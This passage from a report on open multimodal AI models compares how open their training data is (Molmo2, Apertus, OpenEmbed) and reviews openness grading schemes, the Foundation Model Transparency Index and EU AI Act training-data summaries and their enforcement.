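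This may be due to the image tokenizer rather than the data. Apertus uses Emu3.5's tokenizer, which learned only to reproduce pixels, while CLIP-style encoders learn to match pictures with descriptions. Apertus therefore has to learn what the tokenizer's codes mean during its own training, while also learning to handle text and sound.

### OpenEmbed and open search models

Some multimodal models, such as CLIP, produce embeddings rather than written answers. They turn a query and a possible match into lists of numbers that can be compared, and companies use them to search pictures and documents. Google and Amazon offer their embedding models only through paid interfaces, while Alibaba and Tencent release the weights of theirs but not the full training data.

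*OpenEmbed* (Xie, 2026) presents a family of open models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. The team combined 122 datasets into 51 million pairs of queries and correct results. They trained the models to score true pairs above false ones, then added a distillation stage. The *OpenEmbed* project page from UCSC-VLAA, a research group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, offers all 51 million pairs and four model sizes for download.

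On MMEB-V2, a standard set of search and matching tests, the largest OpenEmbed model averaged 81.1 on 36 image tasks and 82.4 on 24 tasks with document pages. It also beat the published results of Google, Amazon and Voyage on two other benchmarks, DOCCI and ViDoRe V3. The 2-billion-parameter version scored 14 points higher on images and 11 points higher on documents than the best earlier fully open model of its size. Xie attributes the gains to factors including a broader range of training tasks and harder wrong answers, such as other document pages. A newer backbone presumably also accounts for some of the improvement over the older model.

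The closest open-weight comparison is Tencent's model of the same size. *WeMM-Embedding* (2026) reports a score of 80.6 on MMEB-V2, but that overall score includes video, so it can't be compared directly with OpenEmbed's separate scores. By Xie's own description, OpenEmbed "matches or approaches" the leading industry models.

Open models that also handle sound are at an earlier stage. *Omni2Vec* (Shen, 2026) describes one trained on only about three million public examples. It averaged 54.7 over the 190 tasks of a newer benchmark, MMEB-V3, the highest score of any model of comparable scale trained on public data. Comparisons with models trained on much larger collections suggest that more data would improve it considerably.

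### Dependence on closed work

OpenEmbed's data is open only for the last part of training, because its backbones come from Alibaba's Qwen3.5, whose training data is undisclosed. Two of the three Molmo2 models have the same weakness because they use Qwen3. The third, Molmo2-O-7B, uses Ai2's own OLMo 3, whose training text is public, so comparing it with the other two gives a rough estimate of how much performance is lost without Qwen.

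Molmo2-O-7B, the version built on OLMo, scores 4.9 points lower than the Qwen3-based Molmo2-8B on long videos and 7.2 points lower on MMMU. Its slightly smaller size doesn't explain the gap, since Molmo2-4B, which also uses Qwen3, is smaller still and beats it on both. So several points of Molmo2's performance on these benchmarks come from a text model whose data nobody outside Alibaba can inspect. The gap is much smaller for pointing, where Molmo2-O-7B scored 35.8 and still beat every closed model tested.

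All three Molmo2 models also use Google's SigLIP 2 as their vision encoder. Clark and colleagues say they found no competitive encoder with open data. *OpenVision* seems to conflict with this, but it compares its open encoders mainly with OpenAI's CLIP, which is weaker than SigLIP 2. Apertus uses no such encoder but relies on another group's pretrained image tokenizer.

Open datasets can also contain the output of closed models. Suppose a closed model captions a million photographs and a university publishes the pairs. Anyone can read the captions, but their wording and what they include or omit depend on training data that only the company can see. A model trained on the captions learns some of the closed model's knowledge and some of its mistakes. If it then scores well, the result doesn't prove that open data is enough, because the company's private data contributed to the score. Once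 the company retires the closed model, nobody can extend the dataset in the same way.

Clark and colleagues avoided closed vision-language models for this reason. They add that relying on one would be circular, since researchers would need a vision-language model to build one. They still used closed text models. Annotators refined Claude Sonnet 4.5's draft answers for AskModelAnything, and worked with a text model in the same way for MultiImageQA.

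This is a milder form of dependence than having a closed model caption the videos. Claude never processed the videos, so its visual information came from Ai2's own captioning model and the annotators' corrections. It could add wording, background knowledge and inferences, and these may still carry over into Molmo2. Clark and colleagues accept that using closed text models makes their process less transparent, and expect open ones to become good enough to replace them.

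The rewritten captions in Apertus's data raise a similar problem, because the models that generated them may have been trained on undisclosed data. But anyone with the weights can rerun those models, so the captions are easier to reproduce than Claude's drafts.

### The size of the gap

Fully open models are behind open-weight models, which are behind closed ones. Molmo2-O-7B is the best stand-in for a fully open model, although its encoder was trained on closed data. It beats the open-weight Qwen3-VL-8B by 2.8 points on short videos but trails it by 1.5 on single images, 4.3 on long videos and 23.8 on MMMU. Qwen3-VL-8B trails the closed Gemini 3 Pro by 5.7 points on short videos, 5.0 on single images, 15.3 on long videos and 15.6 on MMMU.

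On most of these tests, with the exception of MMMU, the bigger gap was between small open-weight models and closed ones. But these figures probably exaggerate how far behind open-weight models in general were, because the ones tested had no more than about nine billion parameters. Alibaba has also released a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, which Clark and colleagues included only in their image-pointing comparison. It scored 58.3 there, below Molmo2-8B's 68.7, so size alone doesn't make a model good at pointing.

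These scores are from around the end of 2025, and both open-weight and closed developers have since released stronger models. In October 2026, Xu, Turki and colleagues still wrote that fully open models "trail their open-weight peers in capabilities", and said the purpose of Apertus was to close this gap. The evidence from December is more favourable to open data, but only for search, which is a narrower task than answering questions or reasoning. On that task, OpenEmbed comes close to the best industry models and beats some closed ones.

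### Data or computing power?

Molmo2's pointing results show the effect of data most clearly. Adding suitable examples gave a small model, with fairly modest training, a skill that much better-funded developers had not given theirs. New data also improved captioning. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on academic video data scored 5.0 for captioning and averaged 62.9 on question-answering tests. Adding Ai2's new captions and questions raised the captioning score to 39.5 but the question-answering average only to 64.8, so the new data helped most where the existing open data was weak.

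Clark and colleagues attribute Molmo2's shortfall on long videos to a lack of open training videos longer than ten minutes, and say that limited computing power restricted training on very long inputs. They added a short final training stage that raised the maximum input from 128 frames to 384. For Molmo2-4B, this stage took 3,200 GPU-hours, over a quarter of the total. It raised the average long-video score from 64.4 to 67.4 but lowered the captioning score from 42.3 to 39.9.

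LAION-BVD, released about eight months after Molmo2, could help with the shortage of data because its videos average about ten minutes. But its captions describe clips of about 11 seconds, so someone would still have to write questions that require a model to connect events many minutes apart.

The gap on MMMU is harder to explain. Qwen3-VL-8B scores almost 17 points higher than Molmo2-8B, although the two are about the same size and build on the same family of text models, so most of the difference must arise after the basic text training. Clark and colleagues suspect that their training data lacked examples of reasoning about images. The training method may matter too. Apertus 1.5 has an optional mode in which it works through a problem before answering, which raises the smaller model's mathematics scores by up to 20 points. Its developers achieved this with published data, so such gains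 don't require private data.

The computation used to train these models understates what it would take to build them from scratch. Training Molmo2-8B took about 12,200 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, or roughly two months on a server with eight of them. That is about a quarter of the GPU-hours that Cherti and colleagues needed for a single large CLIP encoder, though on different processors. The figure is low because Google had already trained Molmo2-8B's encoder and Alibaba its text model. A team that wanted to replace both with open equivalents of the same quality would need far more data and computation.

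Outsiders can't tell how much of a closed model's higher score comes from better training examples and how much from a larger model or longer training, because Google and OpenAI publish neither the training data nor the size of their frontier models. There is no DataComp-style comparison of Gemini's data with Molmo2's, in which the same model is trained on each dataset.

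## How is data openness judged, and how do recent multimodal releases score?

Several organisations now grade how open AI models are, but they disagree about what counts as open data. Some require the training files, while others accept a written description, so the same model can pass one scheme and fail another. Most schemes suit text models better than multimodal ones and have no obvious category for the data used to train a vision encoder.

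### What each scheme accepts as open data

The European Open Source AI Index grades base data and fine-tuning data separately. Base data are the large collections used in a model's first and longest stage of training. Fine-tuning data are used afterward to prepare the model for a role such as answering questions. As Blankvoort explains, developers often publish the fine-tuning data and keep the base data private, so a single grade would hide the difference. Any of the index's four levels of disclosure is enough for a pass, so a developer that names its sources on one page gets the same result as one that releases every file.

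The Model Openness Framework (White, Haddad and colleagues, 2024) sorts releases into three classes, depending on which parts the developer has released under suitable licences. Class III, the lowest, covers the model's architecture, weights and documentation, including a data card (a short description of the training data). Class II adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Class I adds the training datasets and the code that prepared them. Each class includes everything in the one below, so a developer that withholds its training data can't get past Class II.

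The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. It requires developers to release the weights and the complete code, including the code that filtered the data, but not always the data. OSI made this allowance because the law forbids sharing some data, such as many medical records. The developer must instead describe all the training data, including where they came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered them, in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. If any of the data are public or for sale, the developer must also say where to get them. The definition therefore aims at replication with similar data rather than an exact rerun.

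Few releases seem to meet even this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes the data recipe required by the OSI definition. The finding is plausible, but readers can't check it against the ten criteria printed beside it. Those come from OSI's older definition for software, which deals with licence terms such as free redistribution and doesn't mention training data. Mozilla also praises a Swiss consortium in the report's introduction for releasing a model's weights, data and training code, so the sixteen releases don't represent every open model.

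Some developers have drawn up their own schemes. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, define full openness along five axes: weights, data, code, recipes and values. The values axis is unusual and requires a developer to publish the principles it trained the model to follow, as the Apertus team did with its charter. The chart in the first Molmo paper has no such category, but it covers data in more detail because it rates each component separately.

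Developers tend to score well on openness scales they designed. Apertus meets all five of its team's criteria, by the team's own account, and AMALIA-VL earns all three marks in its own paper's scheme. The Molmo chart is a partial exception because it lists the encoder and backbone of most Molmo models as closed. However, it also lists MetaCLIP's data as open, which is generous because outsiders would have to rebuild the dataset themselves.

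### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, grade companies instead of individual releases. A foundation model is a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company earns a point for each one it satisfies for its flagship model. Twenty of them concern data:

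- Twelve cover how the company acquired its data. For example, it must name the five largest sources of its public, licensed, user-generated, human-made and machine-made data, and state what it paid for licensed data.
- Three cover how it processed the data, and why.
- Five cover the data's properties: size, languages, subjects, whether a third party has direct access, and whether the description would let outsiders replicate the dataset.

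Some of these points are easier to earn than they sound. As worded, the access indicator requires only that a third party can access the data, so a company could pass by giving access to one auditor. Wan and colleagues also generally award a point if a contract forbids the disclosure, as long as the company is clear about the contract.

A company's total score is a poor guide to the openness of its data, because it could earn none of the twenty points for data disclosure and still score 80. The table below therefore shows two groups of data indicators separately for the eight companies whose flagship models accept images.

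| Company and model | Total out of 100 | Data acquisition, out of 12 | Data properties, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer, Palmyra X5 | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 3 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 2 | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney, V7 | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Together, these companies satisfied 21 of a possible 96 indicators on acquisition and 3 of 40 on properties. Six of the eight didn't even disclose the size of their training data. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied with xAI for the lowest total. It satisfied none of the 34 indicators about how it built its model, which cover computing power and energy use as well as data.

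The other five companies, whose flagship models handle only text, did better on average, almost entirely because of IBM and AI21 Labs. IBM satisfied all 20 data indicators and scored 95 overall, the highest total in the index's history. It was also the only company to name its sources of licensed data. AI21 Labs satisfied 11 of the 12 indicators on data acquisition but none of the five on data properties, so its customers can learn a good deal about where the data came from, but not how much there was or which languages it covered.

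IBM and AI21 Labs also account for most of the apparent advantage of open-weight developers. The five companies with open-weight flagships averaged 50, compared with about 35 for the eight companies that kept their weights private. But IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while the three best-known open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30. (A later passage in the paper gives these averages as 82.5 and 25.3, which don't match the companies' individual scores.) Downloadable weights are worth just one point in the index, and a company can release them without revealing anything about the data.

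### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40.69 in 2025. Both the companies and the indicators changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions, so the drop may not reflect a decline in transparency.

Most of the 17-point fall in the average score from 2024 to 2025 reflects which companies the team chose to score. Nine companies were scored in both years, and they averaged 49.2 in 2025. The paper and a summary from Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index (*The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025), together report how each company's score changed, though for AI21 Labs they say only that it dropped by less than 10 points. These changes imply that the nine averaged about 55 in 2024, so their average fell by roughly 6 points. The four companies that were new in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5.

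Even the 6-point fall may not reflect a change in behaviour. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from older ones, and added 55 new ones. They also deliberately made several indicators harder to meet. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model's abilities in general terms, but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

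Scores also depend on how the information is collected. In 2024, all nine companies wrote their own transparency reports, which often contained facts that weren't public before. In 2025, Anthropic and Mistral didn't, so the index team searched for public information about them. Across all 13 companies, those that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the rest averaged 25. Less open companies may also be less willing to write a report, so the method may not explain the whole difference. But companies do seem to gain from engaging with the team. The corrections and additions they made after receiving their first scores raised the average by almost 10 points.

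There is still good evidence of a real decline, because some companies stopped disclosing information they had shared before. AI21 Labs reported a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025. Meta stopped describing the instructions it gave to people who created training data. Seven of the nine companies lost points overall, with Mistral falling by 37 and Meta by 29, while IBM and Writer gained. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent.

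Some companies explained why they withheld information. Anthropic answered 27 of the indicators by saying the information was proprietary. Google argued that details of its training data could help attackers plant harmful examples in it. That risk depends on how much a company reveals. A list of the websites Google crawls would help such an attacker, but it's harder to see how the dataset's total size would.

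The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a separate annual survey, dates the decline in transparency to 2025. Any report of a fall to 40 "in 2026" therefore refers to the December 2025 results.

### Ten releases, layer by layer

The Transparency Index leaves out several developers that matter for open multimodal data. It covers only companies, which excludes Ai2 and the Swiss universities behind Apertus, and NVIDIA declined to take part. It also doesn't separate a model's encoder from its backbone. The table below grades ten releases from 2025 and 2026 on each layer of data, on the code that filtered it, and on whether the developer trained on a closed model's output.

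"Open" means outsiders can obtain the data or code, and "closed" means the developer has not released it. A question mark means the grade is not established and does not imply that the developer withheld something.

| Release | Encoder data | Backbone data | Multimodal pretraining data | Instruction data | Filtering code | Closed models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | ? |
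| Qwen3-VL | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | ? |
| Muse Spark Open | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Inkling | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Nemotron Nano V2 VL | ? | Partly open | Partly open | Partly open | ? | ? |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | ? | Closed (Qwen3) | Open | Open | ? | ? |
| Molmo2-8B | Closed (SigLIP 2) | Closed (Qwen3) | Open | Open | ? | Yes |
| Molmo2-O-7B | Closed (SigLIP 2) | Open (OLMo 3) | Open | Open | ? | Yes |
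| AMALIA-VL | Closed (SigLIP 2) | Open | Open | Open | ? | ? |
| Apertus 1.5 | ? (Emu3.5 tokenizer) | Open | Open | Open | Open | Probably |

None of the ten releases has an encoder whose training data is known to be open, while three have backbones trained on openly documented text. Five releases have open instruction data, including two with closed backbones. Instruction data is usually the cheapest layer for an open project to replace because it is far smaller than the layers below it.

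The two rows with only question marks are Meta's Muse Spark Open and Inkling, from the AI company Thinking Machines. Neither the word "Open" in a product's name nor the availability of its weights is evidence about any of these columns. Anyone can download Qwen3-VL, for example, but its row matches Gemini 4's exactly.

Gemini 4's row also involves some guesswork about which columns apply. When Wan and colleagues scored Gemini 2.5, Google satisfied none of the indicators for basic model information, including architecture. If Google discloses as little about Gemini 4, outsiders can't tell whether it has a separate encoder or how many datasets were used in training.

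In its 2025 paper on Nemotron Nano V2 VL, NVIDIA says it is releasing large parts of the model's datasets, recipes and training code. The company has also released much of the text used to train the model's backbone. A partial release is useful for training other models, but less useful for inspection. If a search of the released data finds no benchmark questions, they could still be in the unreleased data. Researchers also can't reproduce the training run unless the missing data turn out not to matter.

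LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (2025) comes with about 85 million pretraining examples and 22 million instruction examples, all public. Its backbone is Qwen3, so it gets the same grade for text data as Molmo2-8B. The Molmo chart lists the original LLaVA-OneVision's data as distilled. The newer version may have inherited some of that data, but the table doesn't show whether it did.

The grades for Molmo2's filtering code are uncertain. Clark and colleagues release their training code, explain how they filtered videos, and promise to make all their code open source, but this doesn't establish that the scripts that selected the videos are public.

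Apertus 1.5 has the most complete record of its training data. According to Xu, Turki and colleagues, one public repository lists the exact version, download script, processing steps, licence filters and training stages for each image and audio dataset. Another records versions and licences for all the training data, including text. An outsider can therefore trace a single dataset from download to training. The team also identifies the data it did not filter beyond basic checks, which reflect the original publisher's choices.

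### Where the schemes disagree

The two Molmo2 models in the table, which differ mainly in their backbones, show how much a model's grade depends on the scheme. The grades below are unofficial and come from applying each scheme's rules to the facts in the previous table.

| Scheme | Molmo2-8B | Molmo2-O-7B |
|---|---|---|
| European Open Source AI Index | Fails on base data, and probably on fine-tuning data | Passes on both |
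| Model Openness Framework, data requirement | Meets Class I only if Qwen3's data don't count | Meets Class I only if SigLIP 2's data don't count |
| OSI definition, data requirement | Fails because of Qwen3 | Depends on how well Google described SigLIP 2's data |
| AMALIA-VL paper's scheme | Middle rung | Top rung |
| First Molmo paper's chart | Closed encoder and backbone | Closed encoder, open backbone |

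The European index's rating of Molmo2-8B is the least obvious. Ai2 published its own fine-tuning data, but that may not be enough for a pass because the index also requires disclosure from every earlier round of fine-tuning. Clark and colleagues treat Qwen3-8B as their model's starting point in comparisons and use Qwen3's chat format, which suggests that Alibaba had already fine-tuned the backbone to hold conversations. Alibaba's instruction data, which it hasn't published, would then be part of the model's history.

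Molmo2-O-7B gets its best grades from schemes that don't examine its encoder, SigLIP 2. The European index separates base data from fine-tuning data, but SigLIP 2's image-text pairs don't fit clearly into either group. Like base data, they were used before the multimodal training, but they trained a different network from the text model. Under the rules as Blankvoort describes them, a grader could look only at the text model and pass Molmo2-O-7B, or include every network and have to decide whether Google's description of SigLIP 2's data is enough.

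The schemes also conflict when a developer has a good reason not to share its data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on patients' scans and publishes its code and a full account of how it chose and labelled the scans. It could meet OSI's data requirement and would easily pass the European index, but it couldn't rise above Class II in the Model Openness Framework, and the Molmo chart would list its data as closed. Now suppose another group uploads ten million images without explaining where they came from or why it picked them. This group would also pass the European index, since the full dataset is public, but it would not meet OSI's definition. Someone who wants to train a model needs the images, while someone building a comparable dataset in another country needs the explanation.

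Some advocates of open AI think public access is the wrong test. Speaking with Baack in *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, Kasia Odrozek argues that unrestricted access can amount to exploitation when the people who supplied the data have little power. For them, openness could mean clear documentation, public rules for use, and control by the community that created the data. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, the Māori language, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Under a scheme that requires downloadable data, this project would score no higher than a company that hides its data to stay ahead of competitors.

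Odrozek's argument is a good reason to grade documentation and access separately. It's a weaker reason to call restricted data open, because a company could then call any dataset with published rules open. Researchers would have no simple way to tell which releases they can inspect or train on.

### Claims that go further than the release

The most common exaggeration is to call a model open source when only its weights are available. Baack calls this "openwashing", names Meta as an example, and urges the open-source community to push back. Meta has long described its Llama models as open source, but Llama 4 satisfied four of the Transparency Index's 12 indicators on how the company acquired its data and one of the five on the data's properties. Google, which sells access to Gemini 2.5 and keeps its weights private, also satisfied four of the acquisition indicators.

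A subtler exaggeration is to call a model fully open because its developer released everything it made itself. The title of the LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 paper describes a "fully open framework". That is fair for its multimodal data and training code, but the finished model contains a text model that nobody outside Alibaba could retrain. Clark and colleagues likewise introduce Molmo2 as "a family of fully open" models, although two of the three use Qwen3 and all three use SigLIP 2. They draw the distinction elsewhere, explaining that they built the OLMo version to show what a fully open language model can achieve. But their results tables put all three models under one label, with open weights, data and code, so the tables don't show that Molmo2-8B's text data is closed.

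Ai2's claims about closed models also need qualifying. The abstract states that Ai2 collected all the new datasets without closed vision-language models, and the introduction says that it constructed all its data "without distilling from proprietary models". However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the answers for one of those datasets, AskModelAnything. Claude is a closed vision-language model, and the paper's results tables include it among the models tested on video. It received only text captions when drafting the answers, so the abstract's claim holds only if it means that no closed model processed the videos. The introduction also describes the answers as human-crafted, but annotators could accept Claude's drafts unchanged, so some answers may be entirely Claude's.

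Older datasets in Molmo2's mixture may also contain closed models' outputs. The summary of the mixture cites LLaVA-Video, whose captions Clark and colleagues describe as generated by GPT, though the citation doesn't show which of that dataset's annotations Molmo2 used. Most open projects reuse dozens of earlier datasets, each with its own provenance, so a statement about newly collected data can't establish whether a whole training set is free of distillation.

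Blankvoort finds the same problem in text models. Developers often claim full openness while leaving out earlier rounds of fine-tuning. A small team may do this unintentionally because it doesn't know how someone else produced the model or dataset it started from, but the effect on people who rely on the claim is the same as if the omission were deliberate.

Xu, Turki and colleagues make the boldest claims of any developer in the table, and have released the most to support them. They write that every training dataset is available for download and that "every stage of this report can be retraced from released artifacts". The three main exceptions concern things that other groups made:

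- The image tokenizer came already trained from the developers of Emu3.5. An outsider can rerun it on new images, but retraining it would require that group's data and code.
- One of the speech datasets in the final stages of training has the name "AudioMCQ GeminiCoT" and includes written reasoning. The name suggests that Google's Gemini produced the reasoning, in which case Apertus learned partly from a closed model.
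- Some of the image datasets are lists of web addresses. When the team downloaded them, some sources were unavailable and others were on security blocklists, so a later user may end up with different images.

Apertus is close enough to fully open that outsiders can find exceptions like these by reading its documentation. They can't do this for Qwen3-VL or Gemini 4, whose developers haven't published a list of datasets. Counting the layers that outsiders can examine is therefore a fairer comparison than counting known faults. On that measure, Apertus is well ahead of most of the table, even with a borrowed tokenizer and some reasoning that Gemini may have written.

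## Do disclosure laws give outsiders what open datasets give them?

The European Union and California both require AI developers to publish a description of their training data, even if they keep the data private. By early December 2026, researchers had found 80 such descriptions published under the EU law, including some from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These descriptions give a rough idea of the kinds of data a developer used. But they rarely help someone find out whether a particular photo was in the training data, and nobody could repeat the training from them.

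### The EU's template

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, using a template that the European Commission published on 24 July 2025. The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the summary must cover every stage of training, but not material that a model looks up while answering a question.

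The template first asks for the total amount of each kind of data, in one of three ranges.

| Kind of data | Lowest range | Middle range | Highest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million | Over 1 million |

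These ranges are so wide that a model trained on FineVision's 17.3 million images would fall into the same range as one trained on LAION-400M, which is over 20 times as large. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) selected that range for Apertus 1.5. Developers also don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

The rest of the template asks for different details depending on where the data came from.

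| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | A name and link for each large one, and a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, video or audio |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Data the developer scraped | Crawler names, behaviour and dates, the types of site, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content |
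| User data | Whether the developer used any, and which products it came from |
| Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it |
| Other data, such as labels from hired annotators | A description in words |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its kind that a developer trains on. If a developer trains on a billion images from public datasets, a dataset needs more than 30 million images to pass that threshold, so FineVision's images wouldn't be enough to make the developer name it. Common Crawl also counts as a public dataset, so a developer that takes web pages from it must name it but doesn't have to list the websites.

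The rule on synthetic data has a gap that matters for multimodal models. It excludes using AI to clean or enrich data, and the template gives text descriptions of images as an example. A developer that uses a closed model to caption a million photos apparently doesn't have to name that model as a source of synthetic data. The same captions would count as distilled under the strict chart in the first Molmo paper.

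### Trade secrets and open-source models

The European Commission asks for little about licensed data because the rightsholders are already parties to the contracts. This reasoning is weaker for a photographer whose agency licensed a whole archive and who may never have seen the contract. In an earlier draft, the AI Office (2025), the Commission department that enforces these rules, asked for the overall size of each kind of licensed data and a separate list of top domains for each kind of data, such as images or text. The final template allows one combined list, so a website owner might learn that a developer used the site but not whether the pictures were taken.

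The Commission only recommends that developers answer rightsholders who ask about domains outside the top 10 per cent. Smaller companies need list only the top 5 per cent of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. In Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller criticise the template for accepting approximate ranges instead of precise figures for the size, composition and provenance of the data.

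The AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties but not from the training-data summary, so a group that has published its entire dataset must still fill in the template. If a group modifies someone else's model enough to become the provider of the result, it describes only the data it added and links to the original model's summary, if there is one. Under this rule, a summary for a model like Molmo2-8B could describe the videos and captions and leave Qwen3's text data for Alibaba to describe. The template also has no separate field for a borrowed vision encoder.

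### Grading the summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, January 2026) introduced the first method for grading these summaries. It gives each summary one grade for transparency, which measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. A second grade, for usefulness, measures whether people can find and understand the information well enough to act on it, for example by making a copyright claim.

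Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) divided the template into 242 checks. A summary gets 1, 0.5 or 0 for each check, multiplied by a weight from 1 to 25 for its importance (*Methodology*). If a section had only two checks, with weights of 25 and 1, a summary that passed only the first would score 25/26, or about 96 per cent, and one that passed only the second would score 1/26, or about 4 per cent. An A+ requires at least 95 per cent, a C+ 60, a C 50 and a D+ 40, and anything below 25 is an F.

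The team found only five documents to grade.

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bria 3.2 | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Bielik v3 | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Phi-4 | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Four of the five passed, and Apertus scored best. Microsoft hadn't labelled the Phi-4 document as an EU summary, but Blankvoort and colleagues graded it because its structure closely matched the template. They mention that the document had no section on user data and that Microsoft answered a question about public data by saying it follows privacy law.

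The grades show how well a developer filled in the template, not how open its data are. Bria AI reported training its model only on licensed data, so the template required little from it. The latest update of the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker that uses the same method, gives Bria 3.2 exactly the same grades as Apertus 1.5, whose training data anyone can download. The evaluators generally assumed that an answer was correct unless something else in the summary contradicted it, so a good grade doesn't mean that anyone has audited the answers. They also counted optional fields as mandatory, so a summary can lose points for leaving out something the law doesn't require.

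### What leading developers have published since March

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (March 2026) that the leading AI developers hadn't published any summaries. Some had released a few sentences about training data with their models. OpenAI's statement for GPT-5, which Open Future quotes in full, is one sentence that lists the public internet, business partners, users, human trainers and researchers as sources.

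That finding is now out of date. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI have all published at least one summary. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, had found 39 summaries by 7 August and 80 by its latest update. Over the same period, the number of models without a summary that the lab thinks should have one rose from 20 to 46. The table gives the lab's grades for some of the main multimodal developers.

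| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.3 | B | C |
| Thinking Machines, Inkling | C+ | C+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
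| ByteDance, Seedance 2.5 | C | D+ |
| Midjourney, image and video models | D | D+ |

On the lab's scale, C+ means "adequate", C means "marginal" and D+ means "inadequate". So most of the closed developers have published something, but the lab considers little of it useful to the people it is meant to help.

Coverage is also uneven. The lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol or for two well-known video generators, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1. Its list of missing summaries is preliminary, and the law may not require some of them. For instance, if Sol is a version of Luna, one summary might legally cover both. The tracker has no entry yet for Gemini 4.

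The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes faults in the summaries the lab had graded by August. No developer had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for the main ones. Most named Common Crawl without giving the version, so outsiders couldn't tell which of its monthly snapshots a model had been trained on. Google used one document for whole families of models. xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child abuse images, the kind of material that had led LAION to withdraw LAION-5B.

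Many of the documents were also hard to find. OpenAI, for example, put its document on a general help page about the AI Act instead of with its model documentation. Blankvoort and colleagues had recommended that the Commission host all summaries on one website.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission couldn't penalise missing or poor summaries until 2 August 2026. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that it can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

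The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said these included developers that hadn't published a summary or hadn't answered informal questions about copyright, but she didn't name them. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and failing to answer that one can lead to a fine.

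Draft rules could give the Commission more time to build cases by restarting the five-year time limit on fines after any of six investigative steps, with a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

By late November, the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, but these were about safety incidents, not training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also reports on an open letter urging the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and the removal of models from the market. This suggests that the Commission had not yet taken those steps. The Commission is reviewing whether rightsholders get enough information about training data, and may propose legislation in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

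### California's law and xAI's challenge

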